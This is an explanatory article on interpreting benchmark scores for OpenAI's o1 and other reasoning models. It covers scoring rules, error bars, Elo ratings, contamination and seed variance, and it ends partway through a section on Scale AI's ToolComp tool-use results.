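# How to read the benchmark gains of OpenAI's o1 and other reasoning models in agentic, coding and multilingual tests

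## What a reasoning model is and how a benchmark score is made

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. It learns to do this mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for attempts that work. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and it soon ranked at or near the top of many public leaderboards. Those rankings are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a method for marking the answers. Judging a lead on a benchmark requires knowing what OpenAI changed in the model and how testers turn its answers into a score.

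### What OpenAI changed

A language model produces text one token (a short word or part of one) at a time, and it does roughly the same amount of computation for each. A chat model of early 2024 normally started its answer straight away, perhaps with a few lines of working. A long chain of thought lets the model do far more computation on the question before it gives its answer. Computation done while a model is in use is usually called test-time compute.

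Asking a model to write more doesn't by itself make the extra text useful, so reasoning models are trained to write chains of thought that lead to right answers. In outline, the model receives a problem with a checkable answer, writes a chain of thought and an answer, and earns a reward if the answer is right. Training then adjusts the model to make chains like the successful ones more likely, and repeats this over many problems. OpenAI has not published the details for o1. Its technical launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), mainly describes the result, a model that corrects its own mistakes, breaks hard steps into simpler ones and switches approach when the current one fails. Users see only a model-written summary of the chain of thought.

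Hunter Lightman, one of the researchers who built o1, had doubted that a system that only predicts the next token would learn to abandon a wrong approach. In *Teaching LLMs to Reason Better by Thinking Longer*, a Sequoia Capital podcast episode, Lightman attributed a change of mind to a newly trained model. It had beaten all the team's earlier purpose-built systems on mathematics tests, and its chains of thought contained passages such as "Wait, this is wrong", followed by a new attempt.

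The launch post plots o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam against the computation used for reinforcement learning and, separately, against test-time compute. Accuracy rises in both plots. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the computation by the same factor, and steady progress along the curve soon requires far more computation. The second plot also shows that a reasoning model's score depends on how much test-time compute it uses, so a published score is only one point on a curve.

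More thinking time should not help with every question. In the same Sequoia Capital episode, Noam Brown, another of the o1 researchers, contrasted solving a Sudoku puzzle with naming the capital of Bhutan. A Sudoku solution is hard to find but easy to check, so a solver with enough time can keep trying until one fits. Someone who never learned the capital of Bhutan could think for two years and still not know it. This contrast is a reason to expect the largest gains in mathematics and programming and small ones in factual recall, though Brown offered it as a personal way of thinking about reasoning, not a settled definition.

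### Four models that are easy to confuse

The usual comparison is with GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model that takes in text, sound and images. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (May 2024) presented it as the company's flagship.

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. o1-preview was an early version that could not browse the web or accept files, and it did not yet support function calling, the feature that lets a model operate external software. OpenAI warned in *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview* (2024) that GPT-4o would be more capable "for many common cases" in the near term. o1-mini was smaller and cost 80% less than o1-preview. According to *OpenAI o1-mini* (2024), OpenAI geared the model's initial training towards science and mathematics and then used the same reinforcement learning as for o1, which left it good at reasoning but poor at general knowledge.

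VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches full o1 model* (2024) reported that the full o1 reached ChatGPT on 5 December 2024. The September launch post already contained its scores, including the most striking ones in the post. For the almost three months in between, the public was using o1-preview, a weaker model than the one that earned those scores.

On 17 December, OpenAI released a further-trained version of o1 to developers, with a new setting, reasoning effort, that controls how long the model reasons before answering. OpenAI's *OpenAI o1 and new tools for developers* (2024) reported that this version used on average 60% fewer reasoning tokens than o1-preview for a given request, so a later and better model does not necessarily reason for longer.

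The name "o1" refers to more than one version of the model. On SimpleQA, a test of about four thousand short factual questions, the *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) reports 47% for the version of 5 December, while OpenAI's table gives 42.6% for the version of 17 December. The drop may come from the later version's extra training or from a difference in how OpenAI ran the test.

OpenAI has since withdrawn o1-preview and o1-mini from its developer service. It has also deprecated o1, which is due to shut down on 23 October 2026 according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. A setting for reasoning effort is now standard. OpenAI's current guide lists levels from "none" to "max", depending on the model, and Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, the manual for a programming library, lists equivalents for models from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI.

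### From answers to a score

Every benchmark score depends on a set of questions, a prompt or scaffold, a compute budget, an evaluator and a rule for combining attempts. Changing any of these can change the score even when the model stays the same.

A benchmark uses a sample of questions to represent a broader skill. Thirty contest problems may represent mathematics, for example, or a few hundred requests to a simulated shop may represent customer service. The prompt is the text sent to the model with each question, and it may include worked examples or instructions on format. For tasks that take many steps, testers also need a scaffold, the software that lets the model call tools and feeds the results back, and a poor scaffold can make a good model score badly.

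The amount of compute used in a test matters more for reasoning models than for earlier models. OpenAI ran o1 at maximum test-time compute in its launch tests unless it stated otherwise, but a tester on a tight budget might cap the number of tokens. According to OpenAI's guide, a model can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens to reason about one problem, and it can hit the cap before it produces any visible answer. A benchmark would normally count the missing answer as wrong, even though the model might have solved the problem with a higher cap.

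The evaluator determines what counts as right or better. It may be a program that compares the answer with a key or runs the model's code on test cases, a human rater, or another language model. Test cases catch code that fails on particular inputs but don't detect code that is hard to maintain. Human raters notice clarity and tone but may miss algebra errors.

That leaves the rule for combining attempts. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Suppose a model attempts four questions four times each:

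| Question | Right answer | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 14 | 9 | 30 |
| D | 41 | 40 | 17 | 40 | 44 |

Pass@1 is the share of questions the model answers correctly with a single attempt. Six of the sixteen attempts are right, so the best estimate here is 37.5%. A tester who ran the benchmark only once would have reported 50%, or zero if that run had gone like attempt 2.

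A consensus score is based on the most common answer to each question. Here those answers are 12, 8, 30 and 40, and two are right, so the score is 50%. With four attempts this is called cons@4, and the cons@64 in OpenAI's tables uses 64 attempts. Consensus helps when the model's most frequent answer is right, as on A and C. It hurts on B because it discards the one correct attempt.

Pass@k is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one of k attempts. Here the model answers three of the four questions (A, B and C) correctly at least once, so its pass@4 is 75%.

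The figures of 37.5%, 50% and 75% all describe the same sixteen answers, but they correspond to different situations in practice. A majority vote requires extra attempts but no knowledge of the solution. Pass@k assumes that somebody or something can pick out the right attempt, which is realistic for code with good tests but not for an essay. Published results show a similar spread. On one mathematics exam in the launch post, o1 scores 19 points higher when its answer is chosen from 1,000 attempts than when it makes a single attempt. Comparing one model's cons@64 with another's pass@1 is therefore of very little use.

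### How much of a gap is noise

Since the questions are a sample, a different sample of equal difficulty would have given a somewhat different score. Evan Miller of Anthropic set out the arithmetic in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and a 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. Intervals built this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For a score of 50% on 100 questions the standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 points, and the interval is about plus or minus 10 points. Halving it takes four times as many questions.

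Some of the best-known early benchmarks were much smaller than that. The 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, has two papers of 15 questions each, and at a score of 50% on 30 questions the interval is about plus or minus 18 points. OpenAI published two AIME figures for o1-preview, 44.6% in September and 42.0% in December, which differ by less than one question. SimpleQA has some four thousand questions, so the interval is only about plus or minus 1.5 points, and the choice of questions cannot account for the fall of more than four points between o1's two figures.

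The formula becomes unreliable on small benchmarks. If a model gets all 30 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the score has no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed that the standard method usually gives error bars that are too narrow when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions, and recommended other methods for such cases.

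The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which is far from true in translated exams. MGSM, a multilingual test of school arithmetic, has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 problems, each asked in several languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in German. When Miller allowed for this with results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on MGSM rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The standard error tripled on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

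The difference between two models' scores is subject to the error in both. Suppose one model scores 50% and another 60% on the same 100 questions. If the scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points and the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 14, so the 10-point lead could easily be due to chance. But models tend to find the same questions hard, so comparing their results question by question gives a more precise estimate. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the interval narrows to plus or minus 9.7 points, slightly less than the lead. This method requires each model's result on every question, which a leaderboard of average scores doesn't provide.

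Testers can reduce the error that comes from randomness in the answers by running each question several times. In a worked example of Miller's, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from zero to one across the questions, two attempts per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four attempts cut it by half. More attempts could never cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. Many published tables still ignore both sources of error. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, points out that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

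An error bar covers only these kinds of random variation. It would be just as narrow if the answer key were wrong or the model had seen the questions in training.

### Reading an Elo rating

Some leaderboards have no answer key at all. Instead, people see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one, and a statistical procedure turns the votes into an Elo rating for each model, on the system that chess players use. Only the gap between two ratings has a meaning:

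expected win share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win 50% of their meetings. A lead of 31 points raises the higher-rated model's expected share to about 54%, and a lead of 73 points raises it to about 60%. These leads reflect a modest but regular preference, though they can look tiny next to ratings in the thousands and large when a ranking puts one model first and the other fifth. By the formula for a proportion, telling a 54% win share from an even match takes about 600 direct votes between the two models, while a 60% share takes about 90.

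An early lead for o1 or one of its rivals therefore raises three questions. The first is whether the gap is real or within the range that a different sample of questions, answers or voters could have produced. The second is what caused it. o1 differed from GPT-4o in both its training and the number of tokens it used for each answer, so a plain comparison of the two cannot separate these causes, and researchers have disputed how much each contributed. The third is how far the lead generalises from contest problems with one checkable answer to a long task with tools or a conversation in Spanish.

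## OpenAI's launch results in mathematics, science and programming

OpenAI's case for o1 in September 2024 rested mainly on three tests: a school mathematics contest, a set of hard science questions and simulated programming contests. OpenAI published these scores at the launch:

| Test | Measure | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | pass@1 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024 | cons@64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
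| GPQA Diamond | pass@1 | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | cons@64 | 56.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% |
| Codeforces | Elo rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| Codeforces | percentile among human competitors | 11 | 62 | 89 |

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as *MAS-OPD* (2026) explains, so a program can mark it reliably and a blind guess is very unlikely to be right. But because only the final number is marked, a model can get credit by spotting a pattern or trying every case. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) point out this weakness of final-answer tests in *MathArena*.

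GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. According to *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), these are the questions from a larger set on which two experts agreed about the answer and non-experts mostly failed. OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to take the test and reported that o1 beat them. The 2025 paper puts experts' accuracy at 81.3%, higher than o1's. That figure probably overstates their accuracy, since experts' agreement helped determine which questions were included, but whether o1 beats people with PhDs still depends on which ones it is compared with.

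Codeforces is a website that hosts programming contests. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a later OpenAI paper, describes how the company simulated them. OpenAI used top-division contests from 2024 and December 2023, all held after the models' training data ended, and ran each submitted program on the full set of tests. It then calculated the rating that best fitted the model's places among the human entrants. By the Elo formula, o1, rated 415 points above o1-preview, would finish ahead of it in about 92% of contests and ahead of GPT-4o in over 99%.

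OpenAI chose "reasoning-heavy" tests to highlight the improvement over GPT-4o, and it ran o1 at maximum test-time compute. The gain was much smaller on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where GPT-4o scored 88.0%, o1 90.8% and o1-preview 92.3%. On GPQA, o1's single-attempt score was 33 points above GPT-4o's in physics, 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* found that other reasoning models also gained more in physics, and suggests that many physics questions break down into simple mathematical steps, while chemistry and biology questions depend more on specialist knowledge.

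OpenAI also had human trainers compare anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult open-ended prompts. The trainers preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not on some natural language tasks. These results from the launch post suggest that the gains in the table don't carry over to everything people use a chatbot for.

### Voting, re-ranking and resubmitting

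o1 has three different AIME scores in the launch post. With a single attempt per problem it averaged 74%, or 11.1 problems out of 15. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83% (12.5 problems). For the highest figure, 93% (13.9 problems), o1 attempted each problem 1,000 times and a learned scoring function ranked the attempts. The last method needs no answer key, so it is a legitimate way to use a model, but it takes about a thousand times the computation of a single attempt.

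OpenAI's post opens by placing o1 among the top 500 students in the United States. That claim is based on a score of 13.9, which o1 reached with 1,000 attempts per problem. With a single attempt, which is closer to what a student does in an exam, o1 scored almost three problems lower.

o1's lead over GPT-4o is similar under either scoring method, as long as both models are scored the same way. It is 65 points with single attempts and 70 with voting. Comparing o1's re-ranked 93% with GPT-4o's single-attempt 9.3% would increase the lead to 84 points, but OpenAI published no re-ranked score for GPT-4o, and repeated sampling can help non-reasoning models too. The text of the post gives GPT-4o's score as 12%, which matches neither the 9.3% nor the 13.4% in the table. The differences amount to less than one problem in 30 and may reflect separate runs.

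On AIME, voting helped o1-preview most, raising its score by 12 points. GPT-4o gained only 4, presumably because it gave the right answer too rarely on most of the problems for that answer to win the vote. On GPQA, by contrast, voting added more than 5 points for GPT-4o and less than 1 for o1.

The spread is wider still in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest in which the top score in 2024 was 600 points. OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training in programming, under the same conditions as the human contestants: ten hours for six problems, with up to 50 submissions for each. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* explains how the system chose its submissions:

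1. o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask of a problem.
2. It also wrote programs that produced random test inputs, and others that checked whether those inputs were valid.
3. The selection software grouped candidates that gave identical outputs on 256 of these inputs.
4. It ranked the groups, using a learned scoring function and the candidates' failures on the public and model-written tests.
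5. It submitted the top candidates in rotation across the subtasks, beginning with the hardest.

This earned 213 points, placing it in the 49th percentile. Picking 50 candidates at random would have earned 156 on average, so the selection added nearly 60 points. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362 without any selection, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360.

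The score of 213 is a contest result, but the 362 is a pass@k score with k = 10,000, because it relies on the olympiad's grader to identify the good programs. The higher score does show that o1-ioi had often written a better program than the ones the system submitted when it scored 213.

Choosing among attempts also raised o1-ioi's rating on Codeforces. The extra training alone brought the model to 1,807, which was 134 points above o1. Discarding programs that failed the public tests raised the rating to 2,092, and the full selection method raised it to 2,214. Selection therefore added 407 points, about three times as many as the extra training.

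Even for the basic Codeforces ratings, OpenAI allowed ten submissions per problem and counted a problem as solved if any passed. The extra submissions helped o3, o1's successor, on one problem described in the later paper, where only 12 of 1,162 attempts were correct. Ten random submissions would have had about a 10% chance of including a correct one. With the attempts ordered by a learned ranking, o3 solved the problem after eight failed submissions. Human contestants can also resubmit, but during a contest they see results only from a preliminary set of tests. OpenAI considered this difference small because the preliminary tests in these contests usually agree with the full ones.

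o3 later made most of the hand-built selection unnecessary. On the same olympiad problems it scored 396 points within the limit of 50 submissions, using 1,024 attempts per problem and a very simple rule: submit the 50 that had used the most test-time compute. It had learned to do some of the checking within its chain of thought, for instance by writing a slow but reliable program and comparing its outputs with those of a faster one.

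Scoring rules still change results this much in late 2026, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find simple, grouped into families of four. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts. They reached 100% when one success per family was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed on all four.

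### What 30 problems can show

Each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 is worth 3.3 points. By the formula for a proportion, the standard error is 5.3 points for GPT-4o's single-attempt score, 9.1 for o1-preview's and 8.0 for o1's. If the scores are independent, the standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors:

o1 against GPT-4o: 65.1 / √(8.0² + 5.3²) = 65.1 / 9.6 ≈ 6.8 standard errors

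o1 against o1-preview: 29.8 / √(8.0² + 9.1²) = 29.8 / 12.1 ≈ 2.5 standard errors

A lead of nearly 7 standard errors is very unlikely to be due to chance. The lead over o1-preview is probably also real, but its size is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 points to more than 50. None of the three scores is a whole number of problems out of 30, so OpenAI must have averaged several attempts. Averaging removes some of the random error, so these calculations slightly overstate the uncertainty. Comparing the models problem by problem would probably reduce it further.

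In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the usual formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. For GPT-4o on AIME, the formula gives an interval from about −1% to 20%, although a score can't be below zero. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 3% to 25% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 87% for o1. Both Wilson intervals are very wide, but 32 percentage points separate them.

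GPQA Diamond has more questions, which makes its scores more precise, but the two reasoning models' scores are also closer together. o1's single-attempt lead over GPT-4o is 26.7 points, or 5.8 standard errors. Its lead over o1-preview is 4 points, or 0.9 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The launch table is good evidence that both reasoning models beat GPT-4o at science questions, but not that o1 beat o1-preview.

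### The GPQA total that doesn't add up

The subject scores for GPQA are noisier. They also expose what looks like a mistake. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* gives the number of questions as 19 in biology, 93 in chemistry and 86 in physics. With those numbers, every cons@64 subject score in OpenAI's table converts to a whole number of correct answers:

| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
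|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 19 | 12 (63.2%) | 14 (73.7%) | 13 (68.4%) |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40 (43.0%) | 56 (60.2%) | 61 (65.6%) |
| Physics | 86 | 59 (68.6%) | 77 (89.5%) | 81 (94.2%) |
| Sum of the subjects | 198 | 111 (56.1%) | 147 (74.2%) | 155 (78.3%) |
| Overall score in OpenAI's table | 198 | 56.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% |

In biology, o1-preview appears to beat o1 by more than 5 points, but that gap is equal to one question. With single attempts, o1 leads by 69.2% to 65.9%. Neither result is useful evidence of which model is better at biology.

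In the voting scores, GPT-4o's subject scores add up exactly to its overall score, but o1-preview's add up to 74.2%, about four points below the 78.3% in the table. The single-attempt scores add up correctly for all three models. o1's subject scores add up to 78.3%, so OpenAI may have put o1's total in o1-preview's column by mistake. This guess does not explain the 78.0% listed for o1, since no whole number of questions out of 198 gives that percentage.

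The inconsistency affects how o1-preview compares with o1. Taken at face value, the table shows that voting brings o1-preview level with o1. The subject scores show voting adding only about one point to o1-preview's single-attempt result, which leaves o1 four points ahead.

Developers generally seem to report GPQA scores honestly. The research organisation Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores for eight models, each from a different company, with its own runs. It found no significant differences, and the largest gap was 2.8 points. The comparison did not include o1, and with standard errors of 2 to 3 points, it could easily miss a small exaggeration.

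### Changing the seed or the settings

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices a model makes while it writes. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each, with different seeds, on AIME 2024 and two other mathematics tests. They report that scores varied between seeds with standard deviations of 5 to 15 points.

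The 15 points at the top of that range is hard to believe as a standard deviation, because the theoretical maximum for 30 independent problems is about 9 points. It may instead be the difference between the best and worst runs. In the paper's final results, where the team chose the best settings for each model, most standard deviations on AIME 2024 are between 3 and 9 points. That is still enough to change the ranking of models that are a few points apart.

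Other details of the set-up also affect scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, could change scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed one AIME score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds. They recommend at least ten seeds for tests of this size. The models they tested had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so the exact figures may not apply to o1.

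Published gains have shrunk or vanished under these controls. The Open-RS developers reported improvements of 10 to 15 points from reinforcement learning on several tests, but Hochlehnert's team found no significant improvement when they ran the models themselves. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. One of these models, with a reported AIME 2024 score of 46.7%, averaged 30.9% over 32 attempts per problem. Some other models scored higher than their developers had reported. Tu's team warns that different scoring rules explain part of these differences, so the comparison is stronger evidence that the scores are fragile than that anyone acted in bad faith.

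These swings don't cast doubt on o1's lead over GPT-4o, which is several times larger. They are a bigger problem for the many later papers that claim an advance based on solving three or four more AIME problems.

### Leaked test questions

A model can also score well because it saw the questions in training. AIME problems and their solutions go online soon after the contest, and developers collect training text from the web. OpenAI guarded against this on Codeforces by using contests held after the training data ended and by searching for similar problems. The launch post describes no such check for AIME.

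Balunovic and colleagues looked for signs of leakage by comparing models' scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. One year's problems may be harder than another's, so they used human contestants' results to work out what 2024 score to expect from a given 2025 score. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 problems than expected, and QwQ-32B-Preview, a Chinese reasoning model, scored about 40 points higher. The effect was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest run by students at Harvard and MIT.

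Tu and colleagues tested for memorisation more directly. They gave models the first 80% of each question and checked whether they could produce the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did so on 58% of the questions in MATH-500, a widely used selection of older contest problems, and on none in AIME 2025. A Llama model from Meta managed 2.8% and zero. The Qwen model was probably trained on many of the MATH-500 questions. In OpenAI's launch table, o1 scored 94.8% and GPT-4o 60.3% on MATH, the larger set that MATH-500 comes from. The experiment is a good reason to give that result less weight than the others, although it doesn't show that o1 had memorised anything.

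Training can also fit a model too closely to a particular test. When Hochlehnert and colleagues re-ran LIMR, a Qwen model with added reinforcement learning, it scored 10 points higher than the original Qwen model on AIME 2024 but about a point lower on AIME 2025.

The best evidence on whether leaked questions explain o1's advantage comes from AIME 2025, which took place in February 2025, after OpenAI had released both o1 and GPT-4o. Balunovic and colleagues ran each model four times per problem. At medium reasoning effort, o1 scored 81.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 6.9 points, and GPT-4o scored 11.7%, plus or minus 5.7. These intervals treat the four answers to each problem as independent, so they are too narrow for predicting results on other contests. The correct margin for o1 could be up to twice as wide. But the gap between the models is 70 points, slightly more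 than the 65 at launch, so leaked questions cannot account for most of o1's advantage.

Although AIME 2025 was a new contest, the same team found problems similar to 8 of its 30 already online. The team judged that this made little difference because those eight were mostly easy. A rough worst-case calculation supports that view. o1 solved the equivalent of 24.5 problems, so if it had remembered all eight, it would still have solved 16.5 of the other 22, or 75%.

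HMMT was a better test of the limits of o1's ability. On the February 2025 contest, o1 scored 48.3%, again far above GPT-4o (5.8%) but 18.5 points below the top 1% of human contestants (66.8%). On AIME 2025, an easier contest, o1 had been within 3 points of the top 1%.

### AIME and GPQA in 2026

Both tests are now of little use for comparing the strongest models. GPT-5 scored 95.0% on AIME 2025 within months of the contest. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, now lists AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond under "Legacy Evaluations".

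The leading models have little room left to improve on GPQA. LLM Stats' *GPQA* leaderboard ranks Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview first with 94.6%, although the page describes a 448-question version of the test, not the 198-question Diamond set. The benchmark site labindex.pages.dev cites an Epoch AI estimate that a perfect model would score only about 95% on Diamond, because 5 to 10% of the questions are invalid. Near that ceiling, a difference of a point or two between models could reflect how each happens to answer the invalid questions.

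Researchers still use AIME problems to test new training methods on smaller models. *MAS-OPD*, from September 2026, includes the 2024 and 2025 contests. These models are far from perfect scores, so the problems can still separate good methods from bad ones if researchers run enough seeds and the models haven't already seen the answers.

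## Tool use on Scale AI's leaderboard

OpenAI ran o1's launch tests itself. Scale AI, a company that began publishing rankings of language models in May 2024, provided an early outside check. One of its tests, ToolComp, covers the use of tools such as a search engine or a calculator over several steps, which AIME and GPQA don't test. o1 has the top score on the larger of ToolComp's two parts, but its lead over GPT-4o looks more or less convincing depending on the version of GPT-4o and how one compares the scores.

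### How Scale ranks models

Scale AI calls its rankings the SEAL leaderboards, after its Safety, Evaluations, and Alignment Lab. In *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), it promised to keep its prompts private so that developers could not train on them. However, a developer whose model is tested may find the prompts in its server logs. By default, Scale therefore accepts a model only the first time its developer encounters the prompts. It makes exceptions for major launches when it considers the risk low, and greys out those entries.

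Scale can't have applied the default strictly to tool use. Its table has at least ten entries from OpenAI, from GPT-4 to a model of February 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo also grades the answers, so Scale presumably sent the answer key to OpenAI's servers. There is no sign that OpenAI trained on any of this, but a "private" test here is one hidden from the public, and the developer may still have access to it.

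Each score has a 95% confidence interval, and Scale computes ranks from the intervals:

rank = 1 + number of models whose lower bound is above this model's upper bound

A model ranks first unless another model's whole interval lies above its own, so many models can share first place.

Scale also has a commercial interest in the companies it ranks. It launched a paid evaluation product on the same day as the leaderboards. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, names OpenAI and Google among the laboratories whose models Scale's data team helps to improve. In 2025, after the o1 tests, Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale. The price was $14.3 billion, according to 新浪财经's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), which also lists Meta among Scale's customers. Several rival developers buy from Scale, so these ties don't obviously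 favour OpenAI, but they are a reason to check Scale's claims against its numbers.

In autumn 2024 Scale AI announced that the o1 models led every SEAL leaderboard it had updated to include them. The three it named were instruction following (where o1-preview scored 87.27 on 1,054 prompts), coding and Spanish. Later in the same post, Scale AI wrote that the o1 models led "on all current SEAL Leaderboard benchmarks", without limiting the claim to the updated ones. It did not list the tool-use results.

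### What ToolComp asks a model to do

ToolComp's prompts require dependent tool calls, where the model needs the result of one call to make the next. A prompt might ask how warm it was in Paris on the day a certain company first sold shares. The model has to find the date before it can look up the weather. About 85% of the prompts need at least three calls, and about 20% need seven or more.

Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *ToolComp*, describe how Scale built and ran the test:

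1. A language model drafted prompts from hand-written examples. Human annotators then edited them until each had a single answer that a program could check.
2. Another model, FireFunction-V1, planned a solution and carried it out one tool call at a time. The annotators corrected every faulty step before letting it continue, which produced a verified answer.
3. Four models, including the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, attempted all the prompts. Where all four disagreed with the answer key, the team checked the prompt and its key again.
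4. The models under test worked through the prompts with live tools. A model that failed to produce a readable final answer could try again up to three times.
5. GPT-4 Turbo compared each final answer with the key and accepted right answers even if the formatting was wrong.

The Enterprise part has 287 prompts and 11 tools, including Google and Wikipedia search, a calculator, Python, and sources of weather and stock market data. The Chat part has 198 prompts and two tools, Google search and Python.

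o1-preview took the test under different conditions from the other models. They used function calling, but o1-preview didn't support it, so Scale described the tools in the prompt and had the model write out its calls in a set text format called ReAct. This may have held o1-preview back. It also means that a gap between o1-preview and the later o1 could partly reflect the scaffold. Scale's leaderboard pages describe native function calling for every model and don't mention the exception.

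The evaluator mattered even more. Nath and colleagues also scored the answers by exact match, in which a program compares them with the answer key and counts wrong formatting as an error. On the two parts combined, o1-preview fell from first place (61.8%) to sixth (38.9%), while the August 2024 version of GPT-4o fell only from 58.7% to 43.5% and took the lead. The paper's tables show Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro replacing o1-preview in the top five, although the paper states that the top five models stay the same under both methods. The team inspected the answers that GPT-4 Turbo had accepted but exact match had rejected, and found them right apart from their format. Exact match is therefore a poor measure of tool use, though it's closer to what a company needs when it feeds the answers straight into other software.

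o1-preview did have a clear lead on a related task. The researchers showed models a faulty step and the annotators' correction and asked which was better. o1-preview scored 80.2%, against 72.6% for the August GPT-4o, a lead of about 5 standard errors. The 1,731 comparisons come from only 485 prompts, so they aren't independent, but even if all the comparisons from each prompt stood or fell together, the lead would still be nearly 3 standard errors. This task involves no tool calls, so the ReAct workaround couldn't affect it. The result suggests that o1-preview was better at recognising a good step than its final answers show.

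### o1 against two versions of GPT-4o

These are the main results, from Scale AI's *Agentic Tool Use (Enterprise)* and Scale AI's *Agentic Tool Use (Chat)*:

| Model | Enterprise | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | 70.14 ± 5.32 | 60.41 ± 6.82 |
| o1-preview | 66.43 ± 5.47 | 55.10 ± 6.96 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 64.58 ± 5.52 | 49.50 ± 6.96 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 59.93 ± 5.67 | 56.85 ± 6.92 |
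| Models sharing first rank | 20 | 19 |

On Enterprise, all four models in the table share first rank. On Chat, the May GPT-4o drops to second rank, while o1 has only the sixth-highest score.

By Scale's rule, then, o1 and the August GPT-4o are tied on Enterprise. o1's interval starts at 64.8 and GPT-4o's ends at 65.6, so they overlap slightly. But a direct test of the difference gives another answer. Dividing each half-width by 1.96 gives standard errors of 2.71 and 2.89 points, and therefore:

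standard error of the difference = √(2.71² + 2.89²) ≈ 3.97

10.21 / 3.97 ≈ 2.6 standard errors

The 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from about 2 to 18 points. If the models were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, would occur about 1% of the time.

The two methods disagree because the overlap rule adds the two half-widths, as if both scores were likely to be wrong by the full amount in opposite directions. That is unlikely, and the square root in the test's formula accounts for this. o1's lead of 10.2 points is smaller than the 11.0 the overlap rule requires but larger than the 7.8 the test requires. When two intervals are equally wide, the overlap rule requires a gap 1.41 times as large as the test does, which amounts to using a significance threshold of about 0.6% instead of the usual 5%. A small overlap is therefore not evidence of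 a tie, although a lack of overlap is good evidence of a difference.

The same calculation for both versions of GPT-4o gives these leads for o1, with the number of standard errors in brackets:

| o1's lead over | Enterprise | Chat | Both parts combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10.2 points (2.6) | 3.6 points (0.7) | 7.5 points (2.4) |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5.6 points (1.4) | 10.9 points (2.2) | 7.7 points (2.5) |

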